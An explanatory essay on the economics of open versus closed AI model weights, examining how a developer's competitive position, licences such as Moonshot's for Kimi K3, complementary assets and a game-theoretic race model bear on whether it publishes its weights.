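# How an AI developer's competitive position affects whether it publishes or guards its model weights

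## What does a developer give away when it publishes model weights, and what does it keep?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest AI models but keep the models themselves on computers they control. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China have all put models on the internet for anyone to download. The main thing a developer publishes or withholds is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. One explanation for the difference is that a developer has more to gain from publishing when it is behind its rivals and from secrecy when it is ahead. A developer that publishes its weights still keeps a good deal, and whether this explanation is right depends partly on what it gives away.

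### Weights and degrees of openness

A large language model is a neural network, made of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit passes its result to units in the next layer, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how much the result counts there. *Old Moats for New Models*, by the innovation economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, describes how training produces the weights. The developer feeds the network a vast amount of text, measures how far its predictions are from the real text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Kimi K3's weights fit in a 1.56-terabyte download, and anyone with the download and enough machines can run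 the model without dealing with Moonshot.

Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending text to the developer's servers, through a chat page or a programming interface (an API). Open weights remove that dependence, but they fall well short of open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides a model into training data, weights, and the code that prepares the data and runs the training. An open-weight release contains only the weights. An open source release, by the Initiative's definition, adds the code and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer built the dataset. Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, meets that standard, so researchers have been able to insert new facts into its training data and watch the model memorise or forget them, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

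In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) split an AI system into eight components, from computers and data to operating records and people, and argue that a developer can open or close each one separately. Anthropic, for instance, publishes the standing instructions it gives its Claude models but not their weights. On this view, "open" and "closed" describe several decisions, and a company can become more secretive about one component while its weights stay publicly available.

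### Why nobody can take weights back

A company can correct a closed model, raise its price, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but once it publishes the weights it can do none of this to the copies other people hold. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button" and that anyone with the weights can remove the built-in safeguards with a little further training.

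Meta quickly lost control of the weights of its Llama model, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). The company announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials, but someone had leaked them by 3 March. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, and in July it published the successor, Llama 2, for open download.

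A developer may keep some control over the firms that host its largest models commercially, even though it has none over the published weights. A model the size of Kimi K3 will not run on a laptop. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observed in a 2024 report that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so legal demands for removal are more likely to succeed against them than against small models.

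A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are published, although it can still keep its next model closed. Other things equal, this gives a company that is unsure of its competitive position a reason to wait.

### What outsiders receive

Most obviously, a developer that publishes its weights lets others use the model. A hospital or a bank can run it on its own machines, pay only for hardware and electricity, and keep its data on site. Others can also train the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning, and turn the result into a commercial product. *The API War*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, says the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model this way. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot had paid to develop, trained it further, partly on data from its own code editor, and offered the result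 to its own customers.

Publishing weights costs a developer most directly by letting other firms host the model. Huxiu's *开源模型商业化转向* (2026), a Chinese press article on how developers charge for open models, lists Together, Fireworks and SiliconFlow among the firms whose main product is running other companies' open models for a fee. These firms compete with the developer to sell access to its own model, and they have no training costs to recover.

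Publishing weights also gives rivals clues about how the developer built the model. The weights file reveals the model's architecture, for example that Kimi K3 consists partly of 896 specialised sub-networks and uses 16 of them for each piece of text. Moonshot also chose to release a detailed technical report and three of its training tools with K3's weights. Some licences, including DeepSeek's for R1, expressly permit distillation, which means training another model on the published model's outputs.

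### What the developer keeps

Developers usually keep their training data private, and some openly say that competition is the reason. When users asked Mistral about the data behind its open Mistral 7B model, its chief executive declined to answer "due to the highly competitive nature of the field" (quoted by Nobel and colleagues). Developers mostly keep the training recipe private too, including the order of the steps, the mixture of data and the experiments that failed. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its code and data. A rival that downloads Kimi K3 therefore has that model but is still some way from being able to make its successor.

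A developer that publishes its weights also keeps its computers and its skill in running them. On 13 August 2026 DeepSeek published new weights for its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone do almost anything with them. The same day it announced that its own peak-hour price would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). To explain why DeepSeek could do both, Huxiu cites leaked notes of an investor meeting, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that third parties could not match his company's serving costs. If he is right, other companies can get the weights for free but must spend more than DeepSeek to run them. But the price rise leaves those companies more room to make money, and Huxiu doubts that Liang's judgement fully holds at the new prices.

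Moonshot's case is nearly the reverse. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that the company had so few machines to spare that it paused new sign-ups in the rush after Kimi K3's launch. Moonshot lost little when customers it could not have served went to another host.

A developer can also hold back its best model and publish a lesser one. Alibaba has tried this with its Qwen series, offering the most advanced version only through its own cloud. A developer that publishes weights also keeps its staff and their unwritten knowledge, but it loses some of the data on how people use its model. Use of a closed model passes through the developer's servers, and Azoulay and colleagues count the resulting data as a competitive asset in its own right because the developer can use it to improve the next version. The developer doesn't get this data when people use downloaded weights.

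### Licences as a middle course

A developer can publish weights and still attach conditions. The recent licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, but it restricts firms that sell access to running or fine-tuning models. If such a firm and its affiliates together take in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months, the firm must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Very large commercial products must also display the model's name. Neither condition applies to internal use. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 added only the display rule (Willison, 2026).

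The threshold counts all of a firm's revenue. A start-up that earns 19 million dollars a year entirely from reselling Kimi K3 therefore owes Moonshot nothing, while a large cloud company has to negotiate before it sells any access to the model. Interconnected calls the figure "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. According to Huxiu, Reuters reported in August 2026 that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of what they would earn from the model. In effect, Moonshot lets others use and modify the model for free but tries to charge large cloud companies for hosting it.

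The developer has kept the right it can most easily enforce, which is the one it holds against large cloud companies. These companies advertise the models they sell, so their use of a model is easy to see, and their lawyers read the licences. Licence terms against misuse are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade.

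How much a developer can hold back through its licence also depends on how far its model is ahead of free alternatives. The Chinese developer MiniMax barred commercial use of its M2.7 model without prior permission in April 2026, then relaxed the terms for M3 two months later. Huxiu commented that a restrictive licence becomes a burden on users when a model of similar quality is available under the MIT licence.

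### Who profits from what others can copy

*Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986), the standard economic treatment of this problem, explains why firms that innovate often earn little from it while imitators and customers benefit. Part of the explanation is appropriability, meaning how far an innovator can keep the profit from its innovation, which depends on the law and the nature of the technology. Knowledge that people can write down spreads more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pass on mainly by showing one another. For example, the formula for Coca-Cola is well protected, while the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best allocation of resources, is almost impossible to protect.

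Profit also depends on what Teece calls complementary assets, which are the factories, sales networks and repair services an invention needs to earn money. An innovator whose invention is hard to copy has time to build or buy them. When copying is easy, profit goes to whoever already owns the scarce and specialised ones, so the innovator profits only if it owns something scarce that users also need.

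Teece's revised paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the British firm EMI, which invented the CAT scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals were not used to such a sophisticated machine, and they needed training and servicing that EMI could not supply. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essentials, as General Electric and Technicare did. Both already had the sales staff, service and reputation. EMI lost its market leadership within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue.

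A closed model is protected in roughly the same way as the Coca-Cola formula. Teece observes that a trade secret works only if a firm can sell its product to the public and still hide the technology, which an API allows. Once a developer publishes the weights, its model is like the simplex algorithm, which others can easily copy. The developer must then earn its money from computers, distribution, private data, or an application people already use.

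How much a developer gives up by publishing its weights is disputed. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that secrecy or intellectual property will keep competitors out for long, and expect control of complementary assets to decide who wins. The economist Christian Catalini, in *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, also considers AI hard to protect, though he accepts that the leading laboratories can charge for the best models as long as they stay far enough ahead. Azoulay and colleagues expect a few incumbents to control the scarce assets, while Catalini thinks high prices will draw in enough new computing capacity to weaken their control.

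Revenue figures suggest that exclusivity is still worth a great deal. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money, according to a report by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open models' share of traffic on the gateway of one software company, Vercel, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Teece's theory predicts wide use and low revenue for an innovator without scarce assets. This pattern doesn't prove that publishing was a mistake, since the same developers might have had neither users nor revenue with a closed model.

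### The claim, and three situations it has to cover

Exclusive control of a model is valuable only if users cannot get an equally good one elsewhere. A developer that is behind therefore gives up little by publishing its weights, and may gain users, attention and help. A developer at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given date, gives up a lot. The claim under study is that publishing benefits a developer most when it is behind, and that guarding weights, methods and staff becomes the better choice as it nears or takes the lead.

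Teece's theory makes the outcome depend on who owns the scarce assets, so it does not by itself show that a developer's rank determines whether it benefits from publishing. A leader that sells chips or cloud computing might benefit, and a follower with nothing else to sell might do badly. Motives are also hard to infer from conduct. OpenAI published its first language model, GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages and kept GPT-3 closed, and it gave the danger of misuse as its reason for caution. Björkegren records that observers noted the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful, and the dates fit both explanations.

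A developer's incentives also depend on whether it is gaining or losing ground. Exclusivity becomes more valuable to a follower as it closes the gap, so it will publish less if the claim is right. A leader whose lead is shrinking still has something scarce, but only for a while. It might guard its methods more closely to extend the lead, or publish its weights while they can still draw users to its other products. A leader that has been overtaken is like a follower in that it no longer has the best weights. But unlike most followers, it has paying customers, and free weights would compete with the service they pay for.

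A developer's competitive position depends on which rivals it is compared with. Meta's Llama models trailed OpenAI's, so Meta was a follower among companies and had good reason to publish. But Meta was American, and the United States was ahead of China, so any Chinese use of Llama was a spillover from the leading country to its rival. A Chinese developer that leads at home but trails the Americans can face the opposite tension, because its domestic lead favours guarding its weights while its international lag favours spreading them.

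## What does a developer that is behind gain by publishing its weights?

Economists studying software noticed long before large language models existed that a company gives up less by publishing when it is behind. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, ask when a company should release program code that it has been selling. They answer that the release must raise the company's profit on some other product by more than the profit it gives up on the code. They conclude that the temptation to release is strongest for a company that is too small to compete, or that lags the leader and is about to disappear from the market.

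Suppose a release would bring in 50 million dollars a year through sales of something else, but free copies would end the developer's sales of access to the model. A leader that earns 2 billion dollars a year from access would lose 1.95 billion by publishing, while a follower that could earn only 20 million from access would gain 30 million. The benefit is the same for both, but the follower has less to lose. Other gains, such as attention, are probably larger for a developer that is behind.

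West (2003), in *How open is open enough?*, reached a similar view after studying how Apple, IBM and Sun Microsystems responded to free software. Computer makers prefer full control because it keeps imitators out and margins high, but it may be available to only one or two market leaders. The rest turn to shared technology when, for instance, their market share is too small to pay for their own research. West describes two compromises. A firm can open parts of its system, giving away the layers that no longer set it apart, or it can reveal the technology on terms that make it hard for competitors to use. A developer that publishes its weights but hides its training data is doing the first. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which sets conditions for large hosts, is closer to the second.

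### Selling something else

The other product in Lerner and Tirole's first condition is usually a complement, meaning something people buy or use together with the free one. Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002) is the best-known account of the idea. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there, so hotel owners want flights to be as cheap as possible. In general, a company gains when many interchangeable sellers compete to supply its complements.

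IBM acted on this when it designed its personal computer. It used standard parts and published the technical details so that other firms could make memory cards and printers for it. Cheap add-ins increased PC sales. But Microsoft was doing the same thing to IBM. It had licensed its operating system to IBM non-exclusively, and then sold it to every firm that copied the IBM machine. PCs became cheap and interchangeable, and each one sold increased demand for Microsoft's software. West writes that IBM spent billions over the next decade trying to regain control, and failed. Openness had enlarged the market, but most of the profit went to Microsoft and Intel, which owned the parts that nobody else could supply, the operating system and the processor.

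Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is the clearest current case of a company that can gain sales by publishing models. It releases its own under the name Nemotron, and anyone who downloads a free model needs hardware to run it. Nvidia also hosts *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July in which a long list of companies urge American policymakers not to restrict open models too early. The signatories argue that open weights let organisations choose a cheaper model for ordinary jobs and avoid dependence on one supplier. They don't mention their own sales, but they include the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the cloud firms CoreWeave and Lambda, and the hosting firms Together and Fireworks, which all sell something that users of a free model need. OpenAI also signed, though it keeps its strongest models closed, so a signature is weak evidence of how a company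 will treat its own weights.

The complement argument does not depend on being behind. *Laws of Tech*, a later essay on Spolsky's pattern, defines the strategy as "make yourself a monopoly by growing the markets around you", which sounds more like advice for a leader. Nvidia leads in chips but trails in models. Its position in models matters because of Lerner and Tirole's second condition. Nvidia earns little from selling access to models, so giving them away costs it almost nothing. If it had the best model, it would have to weigh extra chip sales against a large business selling access to that model.

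Meta had a different kind of complement, the social networks on which it sells advertising. For such a company, a language model is mainly an input to its other products. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter in favour of open models alongside a new version of Llama. Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*, reported that his main reason was Meta's experience of building services on Apple's closed platform. Apple's rules had frustrated Meta, and he did not want a rival to control the AI that Meta's products would need. He also said he wanted to prevent a few companies from holding power over AI.

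Zuckerberg gave two more commercial reasons in the letter. Meta did not earn its money by selling access to models, so releasing Llama would not undercut its revenue the way a release would undercut a closed developer's. He also expected competition to remain so close that releasing any one model would not give away a large advantage. These reasons are nearly the same as Lerner and Tirole's conditions, which Meta meets. The second reason holds only while the developer has no large advantage to give away, and Meta later changed course.

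The strategy can also backfire. Sun sold computers, and it funded free office and desktop software to make them more attractive. It also promoted Java, a programming system that let the same program run on any maker's computers. Spolsky pointed out that Sun was turning both software and hardware into commodities, and asked what it would have left to sell. An AI developer that publishes its weights and has no cloud, application or chip business is in much the same position.

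### Pushing down the leader's price

A free model that is almost as good as the best one limits what the leader can charge. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its developer, Moonshot, charged a third of Fable 5's price for comparable results in coding, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on Guangming Online. Because the weights are public, other companies can host the model and try to charge even less. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that cheap, capable open models may appeal to leaders in Beijing who want to respond to American chip controls, because such models challenge the American companies' high-priced business.

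A leader has no such reason to publish, because it is the one charging the high price. A follower may have one even if it never makes a sale. In 1998 Netscape, which was losing the browser market to Microsoft, released much of its browser's source code. Microsoft's browser was already free, so the release could not lower the price. Spolsky interprets the release as an attempt to stop Microsoft from becoming the only browser supplier, because Microsoft could then have charged for the web in some other way, such as by raising the price of Windows. He admits that the argument is shaky and that Netscape's managers may just have done what their programmers wanted.

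Sun's StarOffice shows how little a free product may achieve. Sun bought the German company behind this rival to Microsoft Office for $73.5 million in 1999 and released the source code in October 2000. According to West, StarOffice still badly lagged Microsoft's product in features, compatibility and reliability after nearly ten years of development. Sun had few sales to lose and strongly wanted to weaken Microsoft. Yet in 2002 Spolsky observed that leaving Microsoft Office was still hard because people had files and habits that tied them to it. One changed keyboard shortcut had kept him from using a browser he otherwise preferred.

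Language models fall between the hard drive and the browser in how easily customers can switch. A company that only sends text to a model can often switch by changing a few lines of code, while one that has built tools and tests around a model has more work to do. Free models should therefore put more pressure on the leader's price for simple uses than for complex ones.

Another reason to doubt that lower prices alone explain much is that every customer and competitor of the leader benefits when its price falls, including those that paid nothing towards the free model. Lerner and Tirole expect companies to limit their support for open projects for this reason, unless the beneficiaries organise and share the cost. A start-up is unlikely to give away an expensive model chiefly to hurt a rival. That motive is more plausible for a government or a company that uses AI on a huge scale, as Meta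 does.

### Users who would not have paid

West points out that many inventors have had firm legal control of a product and earned nothing from it because nobody adopted it. A closed model in fifth place runs the same risk, because few customers will choose it over a better closed model at about the same price. Free weights give customers a reason to choose the weaker model, whereas the leader can attract users without giving anything away.

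A firm can benefit from users who pay nothing. *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) examines why firms freely reveal their innovations, meaning that they give everyone access without asking for payment. One reason is that a widely used design can become an informal standard and discourage others from developing alternatives. The advantage may last if the design suits the innovator's own equipment particularly well. The first firm to reveal its design has the best chance of setting the standard, so firms may even race to be first.

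Chinese developers have won users with their open models. Xinhua, citing data from Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads there over the past year, more than any other country's. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. In March 2026, Hugging Face held more user-made variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. A government-backed programme in Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for its latest regional model, and Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek.

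Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. Hugging Face adds one to a model's count whenever a computer requests a particular file, usually a short one that describes the model's settings. An automatic test that fetches a small model every hour adds 24 downloads a day. A bank that fetches Kimi K3 once and runs it for thousands of employees adds one, and people who use the model through a hosting company add none. Small models that run on ordinary machines probably make up much of the total. The 41% is good evidence that developers around the world try Chinese models and build on them, but it doesn't measure those models' share of AI use. Xinhua doesn't explain how the 10 billion figure was counted.

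Variants are somewhat better evidence of commitment, because somebody had to make each one, though many are only compressed copies. The decisions in Singapore and Malaysia may matter more than millions of downloads, because a government that builds a national system on one family of models has a reason to stay with it. Webster thinks Qwen users might also send more business to Chinese cloud companies. Alibaba owns one of the largest of these, so it can profit by selling cloud services to people who never pay for the model.

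### Help from outside

Free release can also bring in other people's work. The Technicon Corporation sold a machine for analysing blood, and hospital laboratories kept inventing new tests and parts for it. The laboratories published their inventions, and Technicon adopted more than 20 of them without paying, as Harhoff and colleagues recount. A follower with a small staff has the most to gain from such help. Sun said it released StarOffice's code so that programmers around the world would add features faster than it could.

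Publishing doesn't always attract outside help. Netscape's project received only about two dozen contributions from outside programmers in its first year, according to Lerner and Tirole. The browser's parts were so interdependent that an outsider could hardly change one without disturbing the rest. Programmers also disliked a draft licence that would have let Netscape turn their work back into a private product.

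A developer that releases weights can expect less help from volunteers than the history of Linux might suggest. Weights are even harder to fix piece by piece than Netscape's code. A programmer can find a faulty line of code and send in a better one, but nobody can point to the few thousand numbers among Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion that cause a particular mistake. Outsiders can still report failures, write software that runs the model faster, and sometimes publish what they learned from training it further. They can also keep the results to themselves, as Cursor could with the model it built on Kimi K2.5.

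Harhoff and colleagues built a simple model of when a firm gains more from outside help than it loses by helping a rival. In one example, a firm has an improvement worth 100 to it if kept secret. If the firm reveals the improvement, a manufacturer can produce a better version and sell it to both the firm and its rival. If this version is worth 200 to the firm and costs 25 to adopt, the firm nets 175, which is 75 more than secrecy would give it. Some of the rival's gain comes at the firm's expense, but the firm is still better off revealing the improvement if that loss is below 75. The loss is larger when competition is more intense and when the improvement suits the rival better.

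The leader has little use for a follower's weights because it already has something better, so by this reasoning a follower loses little to the leader when it publishes. It loses more to other followers, which may be at the same level and want the same customers. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a detailed technical report, DeepSeek and Alibaba had more to learn from it than OpenAI did. The comparison is imperfect because firms in the economic model use their improvement in their own production, while an AI developer also sells what it reveals and so stands to lose more.

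Being behind also makes secrecy less valuable. Harhoff and colleagues cite a survey of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. A firm that chose not to reveal a secret would therefore usually lose it soon anyway. A secret may stay useful for even less time for an AI developer that is behind, because a rival's next model can make it worthless before anyone copies it.

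A leader may also reveal a good deal if it needs help from suppliers and its lead is safe. IBM was the first company to make computer chips with copper wiring instead of aluminium, and at first it kept the process secret. But it needed new production machines, and equipment makers would design them only if they could sell them to the whole industry, so IBM gradually shared the process. A researcher who interviewed its staff concluded that IBM could safely do this only because it had already established its lead; otherwise, a competitor might have used the knowledge to reach the market first.

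### Recruits and investors

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) predates commercially valuable language models and is mainly concerned with whether openness is good for the world, but it also lists what a developer gains from openness. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, and the most talented young researchers have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A laboratory that wants to hire them therefore has a self-interested reason to be open. Openness also lets the laboratory compare its work with outside standards and show off its achievements.

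Lerner and Tirole report that Apple stopped crediting its main programmers by name, partly because it feared competitors would hire them away. They think many firms accept this risk because visible work attracts good people and motivates current employees.

The benefit is probably greater for developers that are behind, though Bostrom does not compare them with leaders. A researcher at the leading company already works on the best-known model in the field, while a little-known laboratory has to prove that it is worth joining. Publishing its weights lets outsiders test its claims. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with an open reasoning model. Webster writes that the model showed China was not as far behind as most people had thought, and that other Chinese start-ups saw from the attention it received how an open release could help them raise money and hire staff.

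Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had described the recruiting advantage before that success. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that closed models offer only brief protection when technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up by staying closed. He saw DeepSeek's staff and their accumulated know-how as its lasting advantage, so he thought the company lost little by publishing, while its engineers took pride in seeing others follow their work. He called openness more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and said that such a culture attracts people.

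DeepSeek was behind when Liang said this, and his own hedge fund was funding it, so he needed neither customers nor outside investors. His reported remarks to investors in August 2026 about DeepSeek's low serving costs are much more commercial. Both sets of remarks can be sincere, but they suggest that a developer's reasons for publishing may change while the practice stays the same, and that its early explanations are a poor guide to what it will do later.

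Investors' enthusiasm is also a poor measure of success. Red Hat and VA Linux, two companies built around the free operating system Linux, had market values of $17 billion and $10 billion in December 1999. Both had lost much of that value by the time Lerner and Tirole published their paper.

### Using other people's chips

A developer needs chips both to train its next model and to serve users of its current one. Webster lists limited access to semiconductors, which makes it hard to do both, among the reasons for open release in China. If the developer publishes its weights, companies with their own chips can serve the users it would have had to turn away, and it can use more of its own chips for training.

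This gain comes from being short of chips, not from being behind. Meta was behind but had plenty of chips, and a leader can run short when demand jumps. A developer short of chips could also license a closed model to one large cloud company instead of publishing its weights. But publishing has an extra benefit for a Chinese developer, because it can win foreign users who would never send their data to China.

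Openness may also hurt a developer that is short of chips. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences between developers will come mainly from computing power and data. A follower that publishes its methods along with its weights helps narrow the leader's advantage in know-how, but also makes its own shortage of chips matter more.

### Do downloads pay?

Publishing weights can win a developer many users without earning enough to train its next model. In the Mozilla figures, open models earn far less than their share of use would suggest, and Webster sums up the present benefits as "good vibes, exposure, and maybe still a path to revenue". If training costs keep rising, a developer with many users and little income will have to find money elsewhere or fall further behind.

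A developer that was behind and published its weights might have earned even less by keeping them closed, but nobody can observe what it would have earned. Harhoff and colleagues write that most firms outside the drug and chemical industries have earned very little from licensing their innovations, so an owner may earn less from even a protected secret than it hopes.

Still, the older cases support Teece's view that an innovator captures the gains from its innovation only if it has something else to sell. Netscape gave away its browser to sell server software, but the server software did poorly, and the company's new owner dropped it. West thought that Apple, IBM and Sun would find it harder to keep an advantage once they had given up control, and considered their new strategies unproven. Among AI developers, Nvidia and Alibaba clearly have other things to sell, namely chips and cloud computing.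 Moonshot has much less, which helps to explain why it wants a share of what large hosts earn from Kimi K3. The evidence that open weights attract users is much stronger than the evidence that they make money for a developer of this kind.

A developer that is behind may hope that publishing its weights will help it build a model worth guarding. Bostrom observes that a project can start open, benefit while openness has few drawbacks, and close when the stakes rise. He has the danger of advanced AI in mind, but the same timing would suit a company that publishes until its model is good enough to sell. He also notes that a developer that can reverse its openness cannot believably promise to share later models. Customers who build on free weights, and researchers who join because they can publish, have to consider that the developer may stop once it catches up.

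## Do formal models predict that a developer will close its models as it catches up?

Several researchers have tried to use game theory to work out when a company should publish what it knows. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. The researchers write their assumptions as equations and derive what each player does if it picks the option with the highest payoff. In these games, companies generally keep their knowledge to themselves when publishing would help rivals more than it helps them. Catching up brings a company to that point only if further conditions hold. In the game that fits AI development most closely, the most important of these conditions is assumed rather than derived.

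### A race for scientific progress

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model AI development as a race between any number of developers, which may be companies or countries. Each developer's position is a single number that represents its scientific progress. A developer advances through its own research, and publication can move it further. When it publishes, it gains because outsiders fix bugs and make improvements, or because a better reputation helps it recruit. A developer also gains whenever a rival publishes, because it can study the release and build on it.

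A developer's payoff is its own position minus the position of its best rival. Publishing therefore pays if the developer's own gain is larger than the resulting rise in the best rival's position. (The paper uses two subscripts to show who publishes and who benefits, and reverses them in one of its results, so the rule is easier to follow in words.)

Suppose developer A's position is 100, B's is 90 and C's is 60 (these numbers are invented). C is deciding whether to publish while the others stay closed. Publishing would add 3 to C's position and 8 to B's. The table shows what happens if it adds 1 or 5 to A's, first with C at 60 and then with C caught up to 98.

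| C's choice | A | B | C | C's margin over its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 60, stays closed | 100 | 90 | 60 | −40 |
| At 60, publishes, A gains 1 | 101 | 98 | 63 | −38 |
| At 60, publishes, A gains 5 | 105 | 98 | 63 | −42 |
| At 98, stays closed | 100 | 90 | 98 | −2 |
| At 98, publishes, A gains 1 | 101 | 98 | 101 | 0 |
| At 98, publishes, A gains 5 | 105 | 98 | 101 | −4 |

When C is at 60 and A would gain 1 from the release, C publishes because its margin relative to A improves by 2. B gains far more than C does, but this doesn't affect C's margin because B is still behind A. If A would gain 5, C stays closed because publishing would worsen its margin.

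C makes the same choices at 98, when it has almost caught up, so it still publishes if A would gain only 1. It would publish even as the leader. If C were at 110, publishing would take it to 113 and A to 101, increasing C's lead from 10 to 12. In this game, a developer does not close its models merely because it has caught up.

### How much the leader learns

Mladenovic and colleagues nevertheless conclude that lower-ranked developers have an incentive to publish. They start with a race in which every developer is closed and ask which one would gain by publishing. They reason that the top developers are already far ahead, so a weak developer's release "would have only a limited impact on the leaders". The weak developer still gets help and reputation, so it publishes.

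The size of the lead doesn't affect this result. If A stood at 1,000 instead of 100, C's margin would be −940 if it stayed closed and −938 if it published, still a difference of 2. C publishes only because A learns little from the release. The paper calls this a reasonable assumption, but doesn't derive it from C's position or measure how much any real developer has learned from another's release.

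The model predicts a shift from publishing to guarding only if A learns more from C as C gets closer. Suppose A gains 1 when C is 40 points behind, plus 0.1 for every point C closes, while C's gain stays at 3. Once the gap falls below 20 points, A gains more than C, and C stops publishing well before it takes the lead.

This extra assumption is plausible because a leader has probably already found most of what a much weaker developer knows, while a developer at nearly the same level is more likely to have solved a problem that the leader has not. But a leader may also learn from a weaker developer that works under different conditions. A company with few chips, for example, may find ways to save computing power that a richer company never had to look for. In such cases, what the leader learns depends on how much the two developers' methods differ, and the size of the gap between them does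 not predict it well.

C's own gain could also change. A stronger open model probably attracts more outside work than a weak one, so C might gain 6 from publishing at 98, up from 3 at 60. It would then keep publishing even though A learned more from it. But a developer that is already famous may need less help with recruiting, which would lead it to stop publishing sooner. The prediction depends on whether C's gain or A's grows faster as C catches up, and the paper contains no evidence on that.

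### Crowding behind the leader

Even without extra assumptions, a developer's position relative to others affects its choice in one way. C can ignore what B learns only while B remains behind A. If B stood at 97 instead of 90, C's release would lift B to 105, past A, and C's margin would fall from −40 to −42. C would then stay closed, although it would be as far behind as before and A would still learn very little. A follower thus has more reason to publish when one leader is far ahead of everyone else than when several developers are close together at the front.

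The same example shows why a developer might publish only part of its technology. In a second version of the game, developers can choose any degree of openness between fully closed and fully open, and all gains grow in proportion to openness. C's best choice is to be about 43% open. Up to that point, C gains faster than its best rival, A. With any more openness, B becomes the best rival and gains faster than C. Mladenovic and colleagues regard open weights as a partial release of this kind. A single percentage is a crude description of openness, though, since a developer can open or close each component separately.

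The paper also looks for stable outcomes, in which no developer could do better by changing its own choice alone. At least one always exists if developers can be partially open. If they can only be fully open or fully closed, it is computationally hard to determine whether there is a stable outcome in which anyone publishes, but ordinary optimisation software can handle a race between a handful of laboratories.

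### What the race leaves out

The payoff in Mladenovic and colleagues' model gives no special reward for winning, although they describe the race as winner-takes-all. Moving from 40 points behind to 38 behind is worth as much as moving from 1 behind to 1 ahead. If only first place earned anything, C would have almost no reason to care about a gain of 2 at 60, but at 98 the same gain would bring it level with A. A winner-takes-all prize would therefore make developers near the front care much more about how their releases affect the race, while those far behind would decide on other grounds, such as attention or cloud sales.

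The formal models also assume that a developer's gain from publishing doesn't depend on how many others publish, so a company that releases the only good open model would get the same outside help as one that releases the tenth. In practice, outside programmers have limited time, so Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably got less of their attention than it would have if DeepSeek and Alibaba had kept their models closed.

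Those companies also matter to Moonshot because they compete with it for customers, which the game leaves out. In the game, C loses nothing when B improves unless B overtakes A. But Moonshot can lose customers to DeepSeek even if neither ever overtakes OpenAI. Harhoff and colleagues' model includes this kind of loss.

The timing is also somewhat artificial. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of the effects of release on society, points out that the developers in this race choose how open to be while they are still developing. But a company that publishes finished weights gets outside help mostly with its next model.

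For the claim about competitive position, the game's biggest omission is money. Lerner and Tirole argue that a weak company gives up few sales when it publishes. In the race, a company has no sales to give up, because the payoff consists entirely of scientific progress. The game can show when publication would help a rival's research, but it leaves out lost sales, which are probably the easiest cost for a company to see.

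### Publishing to win or spoil a patent

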